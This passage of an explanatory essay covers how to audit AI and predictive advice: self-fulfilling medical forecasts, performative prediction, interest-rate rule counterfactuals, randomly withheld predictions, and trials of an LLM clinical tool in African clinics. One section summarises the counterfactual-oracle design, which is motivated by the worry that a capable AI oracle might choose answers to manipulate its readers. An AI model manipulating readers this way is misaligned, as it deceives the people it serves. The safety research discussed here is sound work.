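After a cardiac arrest, doctors may stop life support for a comatose patient who they think will never recover. The patient then dies, as they expected. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,391 comatose patients, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Thirty-eight experts reviewed these deaths and thought that 913 of the patients (63.8%) would have had some chance of recovery if treatment had continued. That chance may have been small, and the experts were judging from records. Doctors made the predictions in these cases, but a model trained on the same records would learn that such patients die.

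This error makes the system's forecast of death look more accurate than it was, and its advice to stop treatment look correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it came about, as when the patient would have died anyway. Both produce the same ledger entry, so collecting more entries won't help anyone tell them apart.

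*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would reduce the distortion, but many of the cases left at full weight would be patients whom doctors treated despite a gloomy prediction. The doctors probably had reasons for these exceptions that the ledger may not record.

A model can be accurate and still do harm this way. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours predict shorter survival but respond better to radiotherapy, so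 the centre now treats only the patients who don't benefit from it.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy:

| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive at six months when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 100 |

The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 when twenty more patients die, because more of its predictions of death come true. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

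Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on who gained or lost treatment when the model arrived:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
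| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table holds when the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. Few hospitals meet these conditions, so I would use the table as a warning against trusting the AUC, not as a test for harm.

Calibration is no safer as a measure of whether a model improves treatment. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved any treatment decision. If doctors had changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes, the model's risks would no longer have been right. So they must either have kept treating each kind of patient as before or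 changed treatment only where it made no difference to the outcome.

### Systems that learn from their own results

When a model's accuracy falls, developers often retrain it on recent records. If people acted on the old model's predictions, those records include their reactions, and the error in the ledger carries over into the retrained model's advice.

If the vendor of the electrocardiogram model retrained it on the group whose doctors got warnings, the new version would learn that patients like those the old version flagged die 16% of the time, although 23% of them would die without a warning. The new version might then stop flagging some of these patients, and more of them would die.

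A self-fulfilling forecast causes the opposite error, making the new version of the model too pessimistic. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model puts some stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold. They stop getting ECMO, so their survival may get worse, and the hospital won't find out if the technology improves enough to help them.

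Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the problem a formal definition. Let θ be a model's settings, let Z be a case with its features and outcome, and let the loss ℓ(Z; θ) measure how wrong the model is about that case. Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over a fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use model θ, and define the performative risk as

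PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ now appear twice, because changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases on which we score them.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the cases it produces gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. An example adapted from the paper shows the difference. Half of a lender's applicants are in a high-risk group and half are in a low-risk group. Without a model, 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group would default. The lender uses the model to set interest rates, and a higher rate makes default more likely. The true risk rises by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points it is below 50%.

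A model trained on the old records predicts that 70% of the high-risk group will default, but the higher interest rate raises actual defaults to 74%. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, and defaults reach 74.8%. With further retraining, both figures converge to 75%.

| Model | Predicted defaults, high-risk group | Actual defaults, high-risk group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
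| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The low-risk group is a mirror image of the high-risk group, with the same errors. The optimal model overstates the risk. This adds some error, but it also pushes the two groups' results further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. The model is optimal only in its predictive error, and it is the worst of the three for high-risk borrowers.

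The stable model is the most likely to mislead someone reading a ledger. It predicts 75 defaults in 100 and 75 occur, but five of them would not have happened without the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a more general case, in which predictors influence the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes.

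Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where those conditions don't hold and the search for a stable model ends at the one with the highest performative risk. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, which would be false if doctors came to trust the software more after a year of using it.

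*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on performative prediction, which aims to find algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. Low performative risk, meaning low expected loss on that data, doesn't show whether people end up better off, which is what someone deciding whether to follow advice needs to know.

### Advice that loses value when many people follow it

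In all these examples, a prediction changed the outcome for the person it was about. Advice can also change outcomes for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people in a town drive to work on the main road, and an app starts to recommend a side road. The main road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. The side road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 20 cars.

| Drivers who follow the app | Minutes by the side road | Minutes by the main road | Average for all drivers |
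|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 20 | 38 | 36.2 |
| 300 | 30 | 34 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 65 | – | 65 |

When 100 drivers follow the app, a case-by-case ledger shows them arriving 18 minutes sooner than everyone else. An analyst who applied that result to the whole town would expect an average trip of 20 minutes, but the average would be 65 minutes if everyone followed the advice. The ledger can also make the advice look worse than it is. With 500 followers, those drivers arrive 10 minutes later than the others. Yet the average trip is still 5 minutes shorter than it was without the app, because the followers have eased traffic on the main road.

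Trading advice has the same weakness. The first clients to buy a recommended share pay the old price, and their purchases raise it for the rest. A ledger kept while few people follow the advice will usually overstate what the advice would be worth if many people followed it.

To measure these spillovers, an analyst can randomly assign whole groups to different rates of use. Suppose there are 40 similar towns that share no roads. The analyst randomly assigns eight towns to each of the five rates in the table, then randomly chooses which drivers in each town get the advice. Comparing drivers with and without advice in the same town measures its benefit to one person at that rate of use. Comparing drivers without advice across towns measures the spillover: their trip falls from 40 minutes to 38, 34 and then 30 as more of their neighbours get advice. Comparing the averages for whole towns shows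 that the best rate here is 30%.

Such a trial needs many groups. Drivers in one town sit in the same traffic, so 40 towns with 1,000 drivers each provide closer to 40 observations than 40,000. If the towns share a motorway, advice in one will affect trips in another, and the comparison will be wrong.

The electrocardiogram trial may have had spillovers too. It randomised individual patients, so the same doctor could have had patients in both groups. The trial would have overstated the benefit of the warnings if doctors gave flagged patients beds that would otherwise have gone to patients in the other group, and understated it if the warnings made doctors more watchful with everyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising which care-givers have access to a model. Each doctor's patients would then all be in the same group, although doctors in different groups could still compete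 for the same bed.

### Why a table of interest-rate advice is not a history

A central bank sets one interest rate for a whole economy, so nobody can randomise the groups. Economists do have something that looks like a ledger, though, because they have long compared actual rates with the recommendations of simple formulas. The best known is the Taylor rule of 1993. The version in the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of a report to Congress, is

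recommended rate = r + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + (u* − u)

Here r is the interest rate, after inflation, that the economy can sustain in the long run, π is inflation over the past year, u is unemployment, and u* is its long-run level. If r is 1%, inflation is 3%, and unemployment is at its long-run level, the rule gives a recommended interest rate of 4.5%.

A newsletter, *Monetary Rules Report* (2026), compared such rules with the actual rate in January and did so again in its April issue and July issue:

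| Date in 2026 | Original Taylor rule | Modified Taylor rule | Actual target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 3.94% | 4.00% | 3.50–3.75% |
| 28 April | 4.66% | 3.99% | 3.50–3.75% |
| 28 July | 6.01% | 4.24% | 3.50–3.75% |

The July figure in the second column is based on conditions in an economy where the Federal Reserve had kept its rate at 3.75% or below. If it had followed the Taylor rule in January and April, inflation might have been slightly lower by July, which would have lowered the recommended rate. The column therefore doesn't show the path that interest rates would have taken under the rule. Interest rates take time to affect the economy, so the difference over six months would probably be small, but over ten years it could be very large. The Federal Reserve's own chart comes with a warning that the economy would have evolved differently under any of the rules.

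The first-difference rule in the same report makes the problem especially clear. It takes last quarter's actual rate, adds half the gap between inflation and 2%, and subtracts the past year's rise in unemployment. If inflation stays at 3% and unemployment doesn't change, the rule always gives a rate half a percentage point above last quarter's actual rate. With the actual rate fixed at about 3.6%, the table would show 4.1% every quarter. A central bank that followed the rule for four quarters would reach 5.6%, unless inflation fell.

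The Philadelphia Fed's *Monetary Policy Benchmarks* (2026) contains forecasts in which the economy responds to the recommended interest rate. In March, its model predicted that output would recover faster under the 1993 rule than under its baseline rule, but that inflation would be higher, which would then raise the recommended rate. This is the right kind of comparison, but its accuracy depends on the model.

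In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that models based on past data can fail when policy changes, because the patterns in that data depend partly on how people expected policymakers to behave. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government tried to exploit this by keeping inflation permanently high, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment would rise again. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, would apply just as well to an AI adviser whose recommendations a central bank was known to follow.

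Small departures from existing policy may avoid this problem. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that the public will take a long time to notice a modest enough change in policy. Estimating the effect of one slightly different decision is therefore safer than estimating the effect of following a rule for ten years.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, give a method for estimating how the economy responds to different paths of interest rates. It uses past surprises, when a central bank departed from its usual behaviour.

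Suppose an oil shock raises inflation by 2 points, and the central bank raises its rate by 1 point. We want to know what would have happened under a rule that raises the rate by 2 points for every point of extra inflation. A ledger would list its advice as a rise of 4 points. But suppose past surprises show that each extra point on the rate lowers inflation by half a point. If s is the extra rise, the rule holds when

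1 + s = 2 × (2 − 0.5s)

This gives s = 1.5. Under the rule, the rate would have risen by 2.5 points, and inflation by 1.25.

The full method solves an equation like this for every future date at once, because people also respond to the rates they expect later. An older method, by Sims and Zha, enforces the new rule with a fresh surprise in each period, so people in the calculation keep expecting the old rule. McKay and Wolf combine several kinds of surprise at the start, so that people expect the path of rates the new rule would produce. If people respond only to that path and not to the reason for it, they will behave as if the rule had changed, and the Lucas critique no longer applies.

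That condition doesn't hold if people treat a rate change as a clue to something the central bank knows and they don't. The method also assumes effects are proportional, so a 2-point rise has twice the effect of a 1-point rise. It is poorly suited to changes in the inflation target. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) calls a closely related result "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique".

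An exact answer would also require evidence on surprises about interest rates at every future date, and economists have evidence on only a few kinds of surprise. McKay and Wolf combine these to match the rule as closely as they can. With two well-known series of surprises, one short-lived and one more gradual, they could closely match several alternative rules after one type of economic shock, but not a rule that held the rate constant.

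*Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2026) examines how much can be learned from past data without a model of the economy. It estimates that in the Great Recession, a central bank trying to stabilise output and inflation would have cut its interest rate to about −5% if that had been possible. The data alone gave similar results to the data combined with models.

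The data alone showed little about how a different interest rate policy would have affected the inflation that followed the summer of 2021. Inflation looked likely to last, so the answer depended on the effects of rates far in the future, but past surprises had mostly moved rates only briefly. Caravello and colleagues therefore used several models that fitted the available evidence about equally well but gave different results. In some, the central bank could reduce inflation with little loss of output by promising tighter policy later, and could even keep rates lower at first. In a model where firms give less weight to the distant future when setting prices, it had to raise rates faster and accept lower output. An analyst estimating how years of following an AI's advice on interest rates would have turned out should therefore report results from several models.

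### Withholding advice at random

Checking forecasts is simpler when the advice concerns many separate cases. The system makes a prediction for every case, but a computer randomly picks some cases in which nobody sees the prediction. The keeper stores those hidden predictions and scores accuracy only on them. The hospital thus runs the system silently for a random share of its patients and uses it for the rest.

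Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design of this kind for a more alarming problem. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. They worried that a very capable one might choose answers that manipulate its readers. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only in rare cases, called erasures, when nobody reads its answer. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

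R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score for stating the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what F would be if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling answers because what happens after people read an answer no longer affects the reward.

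Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could see a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when people saw a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were visible. If the researchers had repeatedly retrained it on the visible cases instead, both its forecast for that company and the company's profit would have settled at 10.5.

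A shadow ledger needs only the hidden cases and their scores, whether or not anyone uses the scores to train the system. The hidden cases must actually happen, though. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the AI's model of the world. This may improve the AI's incentives, but it gives the ledger's keeper nothing to score.

Cases in which the forecast is hidden show how accurate it is when nobody reacts to it. In the electrocardiogram trial, the death rate to compare with the model's predictions is the 23% among flagged patients whose doctors saw no warning. Measuring what the warnings achieved requires comparing that rate with the 16% among flagged patients whose doctors did see one, much as the bail trial compared cases in which the judge did and didn't see the score. This comparison still doesn't show which of the doctors' responses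 helped. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking an oracle whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

People may also react to something other than the hidden forecast. If a hospital hid a model's predictions for cardiac arrest patients, doctors would still withdraw life support from patients who looked hopeless to them, and many of the hidden forecasts of death would come true as a result. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question during an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A doctor who consults a chatbot when the hospital's own prediction is hidden causes the same problem. Hiding a navigation app's recommendation from one driver doesn't remove the traffic caused by recommendations to other drivers, so the analyst would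 have to hide the recommendations from a whole town.

Hidden cases can also protect later versions of a model. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose keeping a "holdout set" of people whose care the model's score doesn't guide, and using their results to update the score. The set needs to be large enough to update the score well, but a larger set leaves more people without the score's benefit. The paper gives methods for finding the best size and applies them to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

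The compromise can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a hospital's system flags 1,000 patients a year, and its warnings work as well as those in the electrocardiogram trial. If the hospital hides 50 of the warnings, three or four patients will die who would otherwise have lived. It will also learn little, because a death rate based on 50 patients has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Hiding 500 warnings would reduce the margin to about 4 points, but 35 patients would die as a result. The best time to withhold warnings is therefore before anyone knows they work. After that, a hospital can still hide predictions when a missed one would do little harm, but it would be hard to justify hiding warnings like these.

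## What audits of medical advice show

Most audits of medical advice rely on process grading, usually by experts who read the record of a visit. Experts can grade advice that nobody followed, so their grades could substitute for the outcome missing from the last row of the ledger, but only if decisions with better grades also leave patients better off.

Three recent studies of language models in African clinics help to test this. Each collected grades from experts who saw only the notes, along with evidence gathered closer to the patient. In all three, AI assistance clearly improved the grades, but the other evidence showed little or no clear improvement.

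### Penda Health's 2025 rollout

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that checks the officer's notes during the visit. When the officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded by newer ones. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

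From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing them its advice. The study compared 39,849 visits.

Penda used the alerts logged in both groups to calculate a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's final check of any part of the record was red. For example, a visit is left in red if an officer sees a red alert about an unnecessary antibiotic and changes nothing, whereas removing the drug will probably turn the next check yellow or green.

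In the first month, the rate was about 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda's staff watched officers at work and found reasons other than deliberate rejection of the advice. The system slowed down when many officers used it at once, and early on the red alerts didn't always appear. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine. Others may have seen the alerts without reading them. Penda made the software faster, coached the officers and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20% among officers with access and stayed at 40% among the rest. A ledger that counted every unchanged red alert in February as an override would have included many that nobody saw in time.

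A lower rate doesn't prove that care improved, because AI Consult's alerts are based only on what the officer types. An officer could clear an alert about a missing question by adding a line to the notes without asking the question, and had a reason to do so once Penda was comparing rates. Grades from independent physicians provide some reassurance. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment was left in red, 54% where it was left in yellow and 34% where it was left in green. For the choice of diagnostic tests, though, the error rate did not differ by colour.

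Officers with access also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which at least one part of the record was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for officers without access. This is good news if the officers were learning, but it means that after a few weeks with the tool, a ledger can't treat an officer's first answer as a decision made without AI, even if the officer writes it down before seeing any advice.

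### Better grades, similar patients

To grade the care, 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, diagnostic errors were 16% less common among officers with the tool (95% interval 7% to 24%), and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). That is about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits.

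The physicians often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error scored 0.22, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to see, so it probably didn't create the difference found here. Note length is a bigger concern. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with access and 490 without. An officer who writes more may look more careful while treating the patient the same way.

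Using another language model as the grader may overstate the benefit of the advice. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 22% when GPT-4.1 did the grading and 13% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates from model graders may have been larger because a model had already been assessing the officers' notes. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

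Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with access said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

Another finding from these calls shows that outcomes can mislead too. Patients who had received a drug the reviewers considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were satisfied if they got medicine, whether or not they needed it. If Penda's ledger had counted a visit to another clinic as a bad outcome, it would have favoured officers who handed out unnecessary drugs.

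Silent alerts are also easy to misread. Penda's staff reported 12 cases of harm or possible harm during the study, five of them among patients of officers without access. In three of those five, AI Consult had raised a silent red alert that might have prevented the problem if the officer had seen it. One of these cases involved a young adult with chest pain who later died.

A red alert alone is weak evidence that the AI would have saved this patient. About 40% of all visits without access were left in red, so about two of any five would have had a red alert even if the alerts were unrelated to harm. The alerts in this case are better evidence because they identified the relevant problem, but showing them might not have been enough. The group with access also had three cases in which following the alerts might have prevented or reduced harm, including the death of an infant whose officer may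 never have seen them. To find out how useful such alerts are, an auditor would also have to count how often they appear in visits that end well.

### The 2026 trial

A separate trial at 16 Penda clinics began a few days after the rollout ended and measured patients' outcomes more carefully. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

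The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher-level facility, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing whether the officer had used the AI. The outcome therefore still involved expert judgement, but of what happened after the visit.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. From these counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

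Both figures can be correct, as this invented example shows:

| Clinic | Patients with AI | Treatment failed | Patients without AI | Treatment failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk patients | 3,000 | 90 (3.0%) | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) |
| Lower-risk patients | 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) | 3,000 | 60 (2.0%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 105 (2.6%) | 4,000 | 100 (2.5%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic. But most of the patients with AI attend the clinic where failure is more common, so their overall failure rate is slightly higher than that of patients without AI. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

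Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss why their figures point in opposite directions, but the share of patients who saw an officer with the AI differed widely between clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the AI and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The 2025 rollout limited this problem by randomising officers within each clinic.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better comparison, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The AI group had eight more patients whose treatment failed, but a reader could easily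 think it had fewer. Anyone publishing results from a ledger should give both the raw counts and the adjusted estimate.

### Why the grades and outcomes could both be right

In the same trial, the family physicians graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the AI, the odds of a better grade were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, called the overall findings "reassuring but also sobering" in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

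One reason grades could improve this much without a clear change in outcomes is that many people who go to a primary care clinic get better even if their treatment is wrong. The 2025 figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. In the 2026 trial, treatment failed for 2% of patients without it. If the 2025 error rate still applied, fewer than one error in 25 could have led to a treatment failure.

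If the AI prevented 13% of treatment errors and failures fell in proportion, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or about 2.5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues' estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures to 1 more, so it is consistent with both that effect and none. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients if outcomes were as clustered by officer as they assumed. Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

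Fourteen days is also too short to show the benefit of some good decisions, such as treating high blood pressure, which may prevent a stroke years later.

There is still some reason to doubt the grades. The researchers also checked a few decisions against specific criteria, and the AI made no clear difference to those. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment (which could mean no antibiotic) with the AI and 46% without it (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55). Officers with the AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked, and officers without it in 5.5%. These measures cover only a small part of primary care, but one might expect a large improvement in treatment plans to improve at least one of them.

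Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, so it needs confirmation, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes.

### What reviewers thought of the red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial, along with what the officers did about them:

| Question | Panel's finding |
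|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The panel thus considered about 92% of the advice safe, but only 28% of the officers' responses justified. Officers completely ignored only 232 alerts, so they had followed the advice fully or in part in at least 484 of the 716 responses that the panel rejected. Bad advice can explain few of these rejections, because only 42 alerts were at all unsafe or inappropriate. The panel seems to have objected mainly to officers who did only some of what a sound alert recommended.

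That criticism may be fair, but it isn't evidence of harm. The physicians had to read the alert to judge the response, and a plausible recommendation may have made any departure from it look careless. An officer may also have had a good reason that wasn't recorded in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Safe advice also isn't always useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time.

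An auditor could learn more by linking these grades to outcomes. The panel's judgement would deserve more trust if, among equally ill patients, treatment failed less often after the 284 justified responses than after the 716 others. The paper doesn't report this comparison, which would be imprecise because the 716 patients would have had only about 15 failures at the trial's average rate. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release grades and outcomes for the 2,000 visits by mid-2027, so that others can test whether better notes went with better results.

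### Graders who had examined the patient

A grader who sees only a health worker's notes can't notice what the health worker failed to write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Between January and May 2025, community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker then wrote a revised version. Nobody carried out either plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient, and later graded both plans without being told which was which.

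For each patient, this design produces one plan made by a human alone and one made by a human with AI. It doesn't show the outcome of either plan, because the patient received the physician's treatment.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits, they said the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians mostly disagreed. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and this share fell by only about 1 percentage point after the AI's comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out necessary drugs slightly less often, but they included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

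The researchers also asked academic physicians to grade the plans for 59 of the patients, using the written records. These reviewers were much more impressed:

| Graders | Patients | Original plans with an error | Change after AI comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 59 | 63% | −16 points |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | Same 59 | 93% | −4 points |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 450 | 64% | −1 point |

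The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers picked cases in which the clinic's physician had judged the original plan especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. With so few patients, the two groups may also disagree less about errors than the table suggests. The two groups found similar falls in the risk of long-term harm, of 8 and 7 points, although only the academics' result was statistically significant.

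Much of the disagreement seems to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often advised treating it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the clinic's physicians did. The academics had more training and may have known more about the long-term risks, but the clinic's physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the drugs. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which group was right. Finding out would require treating some of these patients and following them for years.

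### Choosing which advice to follow

The Nigerian study also tested whether a person can take good advice and reject bad advice. The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to judge whether each suggestion would make the plan more like the physician's.

By that standard, 53% of the suggestions were improvements. The health workers followed about 37% of the improvements and 30% of the rest. Of the suggestions they followed, 58% were improvements, compared with the 53% expected if they had picked at random, so their judgement added little.

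However, the physician's plan is an imperfect standard. The researchers arranged laboratory tests for three common conditions, whose results didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Of 49 patients whose blood tests indicated anaemia, the physicians had ordered a test for only four. An adviser that recommended testing the other 45 would have been right, but its advice would have moved the health worker's plan away from the physician's.

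Overall, the AI's comments did not make patients more likely to get the right treatment for the three conditions. After the comments, the health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, and only one came back positive. Testing 27 of the remaining patients at random would have found about three cases. The comments did reduce the share of patients who had an unnecessary malaria test, from 52% to 48%.

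Poor notes were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the AI the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved a little, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Today's models might do better on the same notes, and anyone with access to the records could check by generating new advice and comparing it with the laboratory results.

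### Drug alerts and sepsis alerts

Hospitals have long used simpler software that warns doctors about dangerous drugs or possible sepsis. Auditing these alerts raises two further problems, illustrated here with invented numbers.

Suppose doctors override 1,000 drug alerts. Pharmacists grade each override before they know what happened to the patient, and the hospital then checks for harm:

| Pharmacists' grade | Overrides | Followed by harm |
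|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 900 | 9 (1%) |
| Inappropriate | 100 | 6 (6%) |

Harm is six times as common after the overrides that pharmacists criticised, so the grades partly agree with the outcomes. But an audit that followed up only those overrides would miss 9 of the 15 harmed patients. It might also overstate how much harm the overrides caused. If 4% of similar patients come to harm when doctors follow the alert, perhaps because the alternative drug has its own risks, then the 100 inappropriate overrides caused about two cases of harm, not six. The hospital can't estimate that rate from the pharmacists' grades and would need results from comparable patients whose doctors followed the alert.

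Sepsis alerts can get credit for detecting cases that doctors have already recognised. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and doctors have begun treating 60 of them before any alert could help. The software flags 54 of those 60 and 18 of the other 40. Its developer could truthfully report that it detected 72% of cases, but it detected only 45% of those that doctors had not yet recognised.

The software may even have succeeded with the first 60 because doctors already suspected sepsis. If its inputs include orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, it can use a doctor's suspicion to detect the condition. The ledger should therefore record both the time of the alert and the time of the first sign that a doctor had recognised the condition, such as an order for antibiotics. An analyst can then leave out the cases that a doctor recognised before the alert.

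The remaining 18 patients still can't all be counted as rescues, because doctors might have recognised some of them half an hour later, and treatment may have come too late for others. Running the alert silently for a while would show how long doctors take to recognise such patients without it, and so how much earlier the alert could warn them. A trial would be needed to find out whether the earlier warning saves lives.

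### Cancers that appear after a rejected warning

Rejected advice is easier to check in breast screening. If a radiologist dismisses an AI warning and the woman has cancer, the cancer will often show up within a few years. Rejecting the warning delays treatment but doesn't change whether the cancer was there.

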